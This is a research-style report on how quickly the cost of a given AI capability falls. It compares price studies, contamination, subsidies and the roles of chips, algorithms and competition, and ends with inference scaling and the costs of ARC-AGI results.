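The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell much faster than this average, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. OpenAI released the model behind the 30-cent figure on 31 January 2025. Roodman and Bye call it o3, though the date matches the smaller o3-mini. GPT-5.6 Luna reached the lower figure just under 18 months later. Before rounding, the cost fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen less than 50-fold over the same period.

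One reason for such fast falls is that the cost of a level of performance drops fastest when the level is new. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

The next table applies both patterns to a task that costs $100 when an AI system first does it. One column uses the average rate throughout. In the other, the rate of decline starts at 66% a quarter and slows to 32% after two years. Roodman and Bye give only those two rates, so the steady slowing between them (a straight line on the logarithmic scale) is an assumption.

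| Time since the first success | Constant 13-fold a year | Fast at first, then slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 months | $53 | $36 |
| 6 months | $28 | $14 |
| 12 months | $7.70 | $2.70 |
| 18 months | $2.10 | $0.73 |
| 24 months | $0.59 | $0.29 |

With the slowing pattern, the cost falls tenfold in about seven months, compared with 11 months at the constant average rate. It falls 37-fold in the first year and a further ninefold in the second. Anyone who plans with the average rate will therefore expect a new capability to stay expensive for longer than it does, and will expect the cost of a two-year-old capability to keep falling faster than it does. Even with the slowing pattern, the cost falls only about 136-fold in 18 months, so the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell unusually quickly for a capability of its age.

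It is uncertain why the decline slows. Roodman and Bye think companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. That would produce this pattern, since competitors can remove the premium only once. The pattern could also arise because the first model to reach a score may need its most expensive setting, where the last few points cost the most, while its successor reaches the same score at an ordinary setting. Some of the early fall in price would then come from no longer needing the most expensive setting.

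Gundlach and colleagues found a difference between score groups that fits the same pattern, but they cannot separate age from difficulty because the highest scores in their data were also the newest. Emberson and Roodman provide better evidence that age matters, because they describe how the same level changes as it gets older.

In the data that Cottier and colleagues collected, prices fell faster after January 2024, even for levels of performance that models had reached earlier, so age is not the only influence. Competition is a likely cause. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a break in the trend of list prices in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original input price and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents per million input tokens. A price war can therefore suddenly make an old capability cheaper.

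Two other sources report rates close to or above the rate for new levels. Both use the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and records their prices. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that the cost of running evaluations falls about 73-fold a year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, follows one level of the index that cost $1.22 a task in February 2026 and $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. The same post puts the fall over a full year at only about 30-fold for "a given level", so the result depends heavily on the choice of level and months.

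CatalystNeuro wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and judge whether each had reused certain datasets. It estimates that this would have cost several thousand dollars in March 2026 and a little over $100 in August, at the same level of capability. The company could previously afford to check only a sample of the papers, but the lower price made it possible to check all of them.

### What price indices measure

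Economists have dealt with a similar problem with computers, where a new machine may cost as much as last year's and do more. They have two standard ways to build a price index for such products.

A matched-model index tracks each product's price from month to month and averages the changes. A new product enters the calculation only in its second month, when it has an earlier price to compare against. Suppose a language model sells for $10 all year, and a better one is released in June, also at $10. The index stays flat because no existing price has changed, even if the new model does work that used to require a $40 model.

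A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price varies with quality, and then removes the effect of quality:

ln(price) = a + b × capability + (an effect for each month)

The month effects show how the price changes at constant capability. The arithmetic is easier to see in this form:

change in the index = change in average ln(price) − b × (change in average capability)

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built both kinds of index from 21,024 list prices. No single test covered every model, so Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 tests into one capability number per model. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year. The hedonic index fell by 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

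This fall came entirely from better models. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but the gain in their capability was worth 0.58 a year, which leaves a fall of 0.51. The index fell in steps as new models entered the market. Half of the fall occurred in February and September 2025, when the new models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5. From January to July 2026, the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28.

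Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. One version of this index rose by 0.31 a year and another fell by 0.48, and the intervals for all versions include zero. Artificial Analysis had measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The data therefore do not establish that the price of a task fell, and they are far too weak to show that it stayed the same.

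Prices can look even steadier without an adjustment for quality. Du sorted models into tiers by price and found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one. There was almost no trend among flagship models, which Du defines as those costing more than $5 per million input tokens. This definition makes a fall hard to find, because a model that drops below $5 leaves the tier.

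### Why an average and a cheapest route disagree

Zhu's index describes the whole market, including many models a careful buyer would never choose. Suppose five models of equal capability each cost $10 and a sixth arrives at $1. The lowest price for that capability falls from $10 to $1, but the average price, calculated with logarithms as in a hedonic index, falls only to about $6.80.

The average is useful, for example, to a statistical agency measuring how much more AI a business gets for its money, because the agency has to cover everything businesses buy. For oversight, the cheapest option matters more, because a person who wants to use a capability needs only one affordable model.

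The rates in the table below are all annual falls, so that the studies can be compared directly.

| Study | Period | What it follows | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Mostly 2023 to early 2025 | Cheapest model, per token | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Best-value models, per test | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | 2023 to mid-2026 | Cheapest model and setting, per question | 13-fold |
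| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Average listing, per token | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Cheapest listing, per token | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |

Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed capability level. That price fell 1.6-fold a year for the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year for a higher level that a quarter of models exceeded at that date. Both rates are still far below 13-fold, so the difference between averages and cheapest routes does not explain the whole gap.

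The age of the two performance marks probably explains some of the remaining difference. Fourteen models in Zhu's data had already passed the lower mark in January 2025, and seven had passed the higher one, so the steepest part of the fall may have been over before the series began. The unit of measurement also matters, because a price per token doesn't reflect savings from using fewer tokens or a lower reasoning setting, both of which Emberson and Roodman counted. This could also explain why CatalystNeuro found a 56-fold fall in the cost of a task over almost the same months that Zhu's index was flat. Nobody has yet properly tested the two explanations. Zhu's data on tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level, and Zhu accepts that the data cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

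Weighting models by how much people use them also changes the estimate substantially. Zhu had 2025 usage records for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The hedonic index for these models fell about sevenfold in a year with every listing counted equally, and about 22-fold with models weighted by their share of tokens. This is a small sample from one marketplace, but it suggests that prices fell fastest for the models people used most.

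### When cheap models score too well

All these estimates assume that two models with the same score are equally capable. The assumption fails if a developer has trained a model on the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. A small, cheap model could then match the score of an older, larger one without being as capable. Cottier and colleagues say developers seem to have used knowledge of the tests in training more often since 2024, which would exaggerate recent price falls.

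A small error in a score can cause a large error in the price. In mid-May 2024, the cheapest model in the data that scored at least 50% on GPQA Diamond was GPT-4o, at $7.50 per million tokens. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 39%, 14 points lower than GPT-4o, and cost $0.13, a 58-fold difference in price. If training on test questions had raised the cheaper model's score by 14 points, the price of GPT-4o's level of performance would have appeared to fall 58-fold at once.

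Chance has a similar but smaller effect. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both ran GPQA Diamond on 33 of the same models, and their scores differed by an average of 2.9 points. The threshold method picks the cheapest model that appears to reach a score, so it favours models that scored high by chance.

Zhu checked for contamination by looking for tests on which newer models did better than their general capability would predict. Ten tests link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Zhu could check nine of them, and six showed this pattern. Contamination could be the cause, but so could other differences between newer and older models. Removing the six tests left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But the annual fall in the index shrank from 0.51 to 0.34 with Zhu's main method and from 0.89 to 0.38 with another, because the index depends on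 how far apart the models are and not just on their order.

It is hard to say how much of the 13-fold figure contamination explains. Zhu's check shows that suspect tests can account for a third to more than half of a measured decline, when the decline is expressed in logarithms. A cut of that size would reduce the 13-fold annual fall to roughly three- to sixfold. But Zhu's index uses test scores differently, so this range is only an indication of how large the effect of contamination could be.

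### List prices and subsidies

Almost all the studies use list prices, but large customers often pay less, and anyone can get a discount by reusing earlier input or accepting a delay. Zhu points out that if such discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than the index, and that the public record does not show whether discounts grew. This is a minor weakness for oversight, because the question is usually when an individual without a contract can afford a capability, and that person would pay list prices.

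Subsidies are a more serious concern. AI companies have raised a great deal from investors, and some may sell access to their models for less than it costs to run them. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr argues that subsidies explain part of the fall in prices, and that the curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

Subsidies can explain only a limited part of a fall in prices that lasts several years. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. Suppose that providers charged the full running cost at the start of that period and only a fifth of it at the end. The subsidy would account for a factor of five, and the running cost would still have fallen about 440-fold, or 7.6-fold a year. Anthropic, the only company whose figures appear above, took in more in 2025 than it spent on running its models. Over a few months, however, a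 subsidy or a price war could account for most of a fall in prices.

Open-weight models allow a more direct check, since margins and subsidies distort their prices less. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year with open-weight models alone, close to the 5.3-fold for all models. In competition mathematics it fell 4.7-fold with open-weight models and 11.7-fold overall. The intervals overlap, but pricing decisions could have had a large effect on the overall figure for mathematics. A company can raise its prices again, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

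### Short questions and long jobs

Most of the tests consist of short questions with definite answers. The capabilities that worry overseers most, such as breaking into a computer network or planning a laboratory procedure, involve many steps and have no answer key. There is far less data on the cost of such work. The 13 data points for software repairs in the study by Gundlach and colleagues are consistent with annual price changes ranging from a modest rise to a 32-fold fall. Zhu's collection includes two tests that imitate paid work, but one covers only 11 of its 782 models and the other only 12. The index that CatalystNeuro used represents such work better, since tasks with many steps make up 34% of it, but the rest consists of coding, science and general questions.

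Longer work also involves costs that a cheaper model does not reduce. A second comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, signed Mira, lists retries, supporting software, automatic checks and the person who approves the result. If a job requires $3 of computation and $2 of a person's time to check it, making the computation 100 times cheaper lowers the total from $5 to $2.03, or about 2.5-fold. For a company that is responsible for its work, the cost of a finished job may fall much more slowly than the cost of a test question. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages and needs only a few to succeed can skip the checking and get nearly the full benefit of the cheaper model.

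## Why costs fall, and how much is due to better algorithms

Four quantities determine the price of having a language model do a task:

price = (tokens processed) × (computation per token) × (cost of a unit of computation) × (markup over cost)

Better chips lower the third quantity, and competition lowers the fourth. Better algorithms, in the broad sense that includes training data and software, lower the first two. They also lower the third, because good software reduces the time chips sit idle. The price is the product of all four quantities, so halving each would cut it to one-sixteenth.

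### Chips

Chips' contribution is the easiest to measure. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate by Epoch AI's Robi Rahman, which they read as a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given amount of computing performance. That makes computation 1.43 times cheaper each year, or about three times cheaper in three years. Emberson and Roodman found a far larger average fall, 13-fold a year, so chips can explain only a small part of it.

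Chip makers have also adapted their products to language models by adding faster memory and circuits for low-precision arithmetic. A general measure of hardware performance per dollar can miss some of the resulting gain, which then looks like an improvement in algorithms.

### Getting the same result from a smaller model

The cost of a token depends mainly on the number of parameters in use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain in an earlier post on the same question that the arithmetic for each token and the data a chip must read from memory both grow in proportion to that number. Developers have found several ways to get the same performance from fewer parameters.

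One way to make a model cheaper to run is to train a small model on much more text. In 2022, DeepMind found through its work on a model called Chinchilla that a fixed training budget gives the best result at roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. That ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use can save money by "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text than the ratio suggests. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, had 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion. The two took a similar amount of computation to train and both scored about 67% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the smaller model needs about a ninth of the computation per token. Some of that gain came from better data. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining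 progress is mostly coming from data* that developers now overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times.

Overtraining makes a model more expensive to train but cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in running computation requires 10 to 100 times as much training computation. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and will cost $200 million to run over its lifetime. If 10 times as much training is enough, the total falls from $210 million to $120 million. If it takes 100 times as much, training alone costs $1 billion, so the total rises. Overtraining therefore makes sense only for models that many people will use.

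Better training data also helps. Patel and Han trained small models using many combinations of published designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were nearly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and Patel and Han think clean data may matter less for larger models, which have capacity to spare.

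In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of a large one. Worked solutions from a strong model are much better training material than ordinary web text because they show each step of the reasoning, so the small model does not have to discover the method by trial and error. Distillation can start only after an expensive model has the capability, which may be one reason costs fall fastest when a capability is new. However, Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on standard tests, so test scores may exaggerate the saving. Distillation also probably cannot turn a model below a certain size into a good general agent.

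A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only part of its network for each token. Much of the network consists of sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them each time. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. It can store as much information as a very large model while doing the arithmetic of a much smaller one. The whole model still has to be held in memory, so this design suits a large service better than a home computer.

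Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight mixture-of-experts models with ordinary "dense" ones on GPQA Diamond. Dense models were cheapest at low scores but levelled off at about 60%, and mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at higher scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, with better data and training, so the comparison does not show how much of their advantage came from the design.

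### Getting cheaper tokens from the same model

A model can also become cheaper to run without getting smaller. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 140 gigabytes. Suppose it runs on a machine that reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second from memory and rents for $3.60 an hour. Reading the whole model for each new token takes 0.04 seconds, so one user gets 25 tokens a second, at $40 per million tokens.

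Quantization and batching both lower this cost. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data to read, usually with little loss of accuracy. Batching uses each read of the model to produce the next token for many users at once.

| Cost per million output tokens | One request at a time | 50 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | $40 | $0.80 |
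| 8 bits per parameter | $20 | $0.40 |

The example leaves out the time for arithmetic, which eventually limits batch size. It still shows why a busy service can charge far less per token than a private user would pay to run the same model one request at a time.

Memory also limits batch size. The model stores intermediate results for all the text in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. Early serving software reserved enough space for every conversation to reach the maximum length. Paged attention instead assigns space in small blocks as each conversation grows, which leaves room for more users. Other methods compress the cache or move parts of it to cheaper memory.

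Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens ahead. The large model then checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. If it accepts four, that pass produces at least four tokens instead of one.

### Using fewer tokens

Shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens a task takes. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached about the same score with 5 million.

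That is nearly nine times fewer tokens, but each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much, so the cost of the test fell only about threefold. The drop took eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. GPT-5.2 may need fewer steps because it does more in each one, possibly with a larger model, in which case more computation per token offsets part of the saving in tokens. Developers can also train a model to be concise. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

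### Competition

Competition can lower a price only until the markup is gone. In 2025, Anthropic's running costs were about 60 cents per dollar of revenue, so without cheaper computation it could have cut its prices only about 1.7-fold before losing money on each sale.

Markups were probably larger in the early market. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden drop in the price of closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, but not of open-weight models, among those that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond. They attribute the drop to competition, because better technology would probably have lowered both prices.

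### Separating algorithms from the other causes

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight prices to estimate how much each cause contributes. They assume that competition among hosts keeps the lowest of these prices close to running costs, so a fall in them should come from chips and algorithms alone. Removing the 30% annual fall in hardware costs leaves the part due to algorithms:

gain from algorithms = (fall in open-weight prices) × 0.7

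gain from competition = (fall in all prices) / (fall in open-weight prices)

Their figures for the best-value models give the following annual factors, which multiply to the total.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Chips | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total annual fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Better algorithms account for about 70% of the fall in cost in science and half in mathematics, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimated rates are about threefold a year in both fields, but they are imprecise, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics.

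The result depends heavily on which models are counted. When all open-weight models are included, not only those that offered the best value when they appeared, the gain from algorithms falls to 1.9-fold a year in mathematics and 0.85-fold in science. The science figure would mean that running costs rose slightly after adjusting for cheaper chips. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed or skills that these tests don't measure. The threefold figure therefore applies to the best options available to a careful buyer. It is the relevant figure for access to a capability, but it is a poor guide to the typical model.

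The assumption that open-weight prices match running costs is reasonable but not exact. When a commenter on the earlier post questioned it, Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts set prices for a fast service, which costs more to run than the cheapest possible one. A constant markup would not affect the estimated rate, but if hosts cut their markups during the period, the calculation would count those cuts as better algorithms.

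The method also attributes any faster price fall among closed models to competition. But closed developers could have better private methods for reducing costs, in which case the true gain from algorithms would be higher. The gap in mathematics is large enough for this to matter. Competition could not keep cutting prices 2.5-fold a year for long, because three years of such cuts would require an initial markup of more than 15-fold.

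The hardware adjustment matters less. According to the title of Rahman's analysis, performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which implies a hardware factor of 1.3 rather than the 1.43 implied by a 30% fall in costs. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic gain in science from 3.2 to 3.5, well within the interval. The earlier post avoided the adjustment by comparing the prices of old and new models at a single date, when hosts ran all of them on current hardware. It found gains of three- to fourfold a year with a regression, and about 12-fold by tracking the cheapest open-weight model in each band of scores.

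Overtraining is a more serious complication. Neither open-weight prices nor the hardware adjustment removes its effect, so the "algorithmic" gain includes savings that came from larger training budgets. Tadepalli cites growth of 4.5-fold a year in the training computation of frontier models. If developers had put all of that growth into overtraining smaller models, the trade-off above implies that the computation needed to run a given capability would have fallen 2.1- to 4.5-fold a year, even with no new ideas. Overtraining's real contribution must be smaller, because developers used much of the growth to make better models, but nobody has measured it. The savings could therefore slow if training budgets stopped growing, even if research continued at the same pace.

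### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

*Densing Law of LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues, measures progress by the size of models instead of their price. It defines a model's capability density as

density = (parameters a reference model would need for the same score) / (parameters the model actually has)

The highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.3 months, so the number of parameters needed for a given score fell about 12-fold a year. This decline is much faster than the threefold estimate, even though it excludes savings from serving and shorter reasoning. The density estimate tracks the models that set new records, as does the 12-fold estimate in the earlier post, while the threefold estimate comes from a line through many good models. Density also counts the full gain from overtraining, and from any small model that scores well because its training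 data resembled the test.

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper pools four estimates of algorithmic progress into the single rate needed for a model of whether AI research could become self-accelerating.

| What the estimate measures | Annual gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to run open-weight models, inferred from prices | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Computation to pretrain language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
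| The same, counting only improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 |
| Computation to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |

The weighted geometric mean of the estimates is 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from about 1.5 to 7.5. The first estimate, by Gundlach and colleagues, gets half the weight because it is the only one that concerns running costs. Tadepalli adds the others because the Gundlach estimate rests on few models over a short period.

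The third estimate is low because it leaves out improvements that save more as models get larger. It comes from an experiment that retrained old designs with and without particular improvements and found a total gain of 6,930-fold over 11 years. The omitted improvements account for 2,700-fold of this, and the pool includes only the remaining 2.6-fold. Using the full gain, equivalent to 2.2-fold a year, would raise the pooled rate from 2.5 to about 2.8.

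An opposite correction is needed because a method that saves training computation reduces running costs by a smaller factor. Under the Chinchilla balance, the best number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation. A method that reaches the same result with a quarter of the training computation therefore gives a model half the size, which costs half as much to run. Applying this to all three training estimates would lower the pooled rate from 2.5 to about 2.1. Neither correction is large compared with the range. A gain of two- to fourfold a year from algorithms fits most of this evidence, and the cheapest models at a given level may improve several times faster.

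### Whether AI is speeding up the gains

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so efficiency could start to improve faster. The most direct evidence comes from developers' internal records, but it is about how good models are, not what they cost to run.

One such record is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss measures how well it predicts text it has not seen:

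loss = −(average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token))

A lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this loss, under the name log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

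METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 models in this record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so the rates may differ for other subjects.

The apparent acceleration may have a cause other than AI assistance. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The company would also have had plenty of unused computation for larger training runs. Such a recovery would look like an acceleration even if the underlying research had not sped up. The loss figures give some support to this explanation. The step from GPT-3.5 to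 GPT-4 was 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years on the slow trend, so there was probably little further progress between GPT-4 and early 2026.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

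METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

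The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, about a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

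Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computation and organisational investment. However, The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

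METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic that METR's critics did not see, so its judgement that AI was the main cause there deserves some weight. OpenAI's loss record is weaker evidence that AI was the cause, because a recovery from a stall explains the record about as well. Google DeepMind's steady index suggests that heavy use of AI for coding does not automatically speed up a lab's progress.

### What better pretraining means for running costs

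A lower loss does not by itself make a model cheaper to run. A developer can lower the loss with a larger model, which costs more per token, or by training a model of the same size on more text, which leaves the running cost unchanged. Better methods can produce a stronger model at the same cost or an equally strong one at a lower cost, and we can't tell from the loss figures alone which of these OpenAI chose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one reaction to the data that describes more efficient computation as a large part of the acceleration in AI research, but that refers to the computation used to develop models.

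Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Because o3 is a reasoning model, it also generates many more tokens per task, so models with the same loss can differ greatly in cost.

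The capability index that METR used has a similar limitation, because higher spending per task can raise scores. Among best-value models on GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the annual gain in score, measured in logits, fell from 1.30 to 0.68 once they held the cost of running the test constant. About half of the progress was therefore associated with higher spending. In mathematics, the gain fell only from 2.6 to 2.2. Higher spending could also explain part of an acceleration in capability, even if the cost of older capabilities fell no faster than before.

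Better pretraining can still reduce running costs later. A developer can use a more efficient method to train a smaller model, and a stronger frontier model is a better teacher for distillation. Automated researchers might also be well suited to improving pretraining. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that an automated researcher could find many improvements in training data just by trying different data and testing the results. Pachocki writes that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

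Faster algorithmic progress could have a large effect on prices because annual gains compound. If the pace doubled, the annual gain would be squared, rising from 3.2-fold to about 10-fold. With chips improving as before, the cost of reaching a given science score on open-weight models would then fall about 15-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, and the period when a capability is expensive would shorten accordingly. Price data cannot yet show whether this has begun, because the longest series, by Emberson and Roodman, ends in mid-2026, only a few months after the break in OpenAI's loss record.

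## Do new capabilities start out expensive and slow?

Falling costs give overseers time only if a capability is expensive at first. To judge whether it is, comparing its first price with the cost of paying a person to do the same task is more useful than comparing it with its price a year later. Prices fall roughly tenfold a year, so nearly every capability starts out expensive by the second measure, but anyone could already afford a task that costs $2 now and will cost 20 cents next year. The comparison with human pay shows whether people would use a new system at once or treat it as a curiosity. It is imperfect where misuse is the worry, since a criminal may be unable to hire the right expert at any wage.

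### Buying a result early

A developer can get more out of a finished model by spending more on each task. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts from which the developer picks the best. The developer can also build a program around the model, called a harness, that makes it test and revise its work. The arithmetic is simplest for repeated attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then for n attempts

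chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 50 tries, at 10 cents a try. Thirty-five tries give an even chance of a solution and cost $3.50. A 90% chance takes 114 tries and costs $11.40, and a 99% chance takes 228 tries and costs $22.80. The developer can therefore get a fairly reliable solution without waiting for a better model, at about a hundred times the price of one attempt, but somebody must be able to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

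Each further gain costs more because an extra try helps only if all the earlier ones failed. In the example, the last $11.40 buys nine percentage points. On a test with many problems, the cost rises faster still because the model tends to solve the easy problems first. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, it needs about 2,300 tries for a 90% chance of solving it at least once.

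Longer reasoning follows a similar pattern. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included a chart in which 100 times more computation at inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80%, according to Epoch AI. That is an average of about nine percentage points per doubling.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI policy, gives a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining computation. By that rule, 100 times as much inference is worth about 25 times as much pretraining computation. Pretraining computation grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so a developer willing to pay 100 times as much per task could have had a result about two years before pretraining growth alone would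 have delivered it.

The rule has limits. Extra computation at inference helps most with problems that have checkable answers or take people a long time, and with many methods it stops helping after a certain point.

### The ARC-AGI case

The best-known example of a capability that was expensive when it first appeared is OpenAI's result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable, but GPT-4o solved only 5% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI had a preview version of its o3 model tested at two settings, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts,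 at $4,560 a puzzle.

The model produced about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so the extra 12 points came from more attempts. At the cheaper setting, each solved puzzle cost about $35, compared with the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. The more expensive setting solved about 12 more of the 100 puzzles and cost $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

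The dollar figures are less certain than the token counts because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize has recalculated the cost twice using prices of related models, most recently o3-pro's $80 per million tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give about $3,000 a puzzle for the larger run. At any of these prices, that run cost hundreds of times more than paying a person.

The public also could not buy that level of performance. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and The Decoder reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, it was the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested at that time.

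Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, collected later results from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
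| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |

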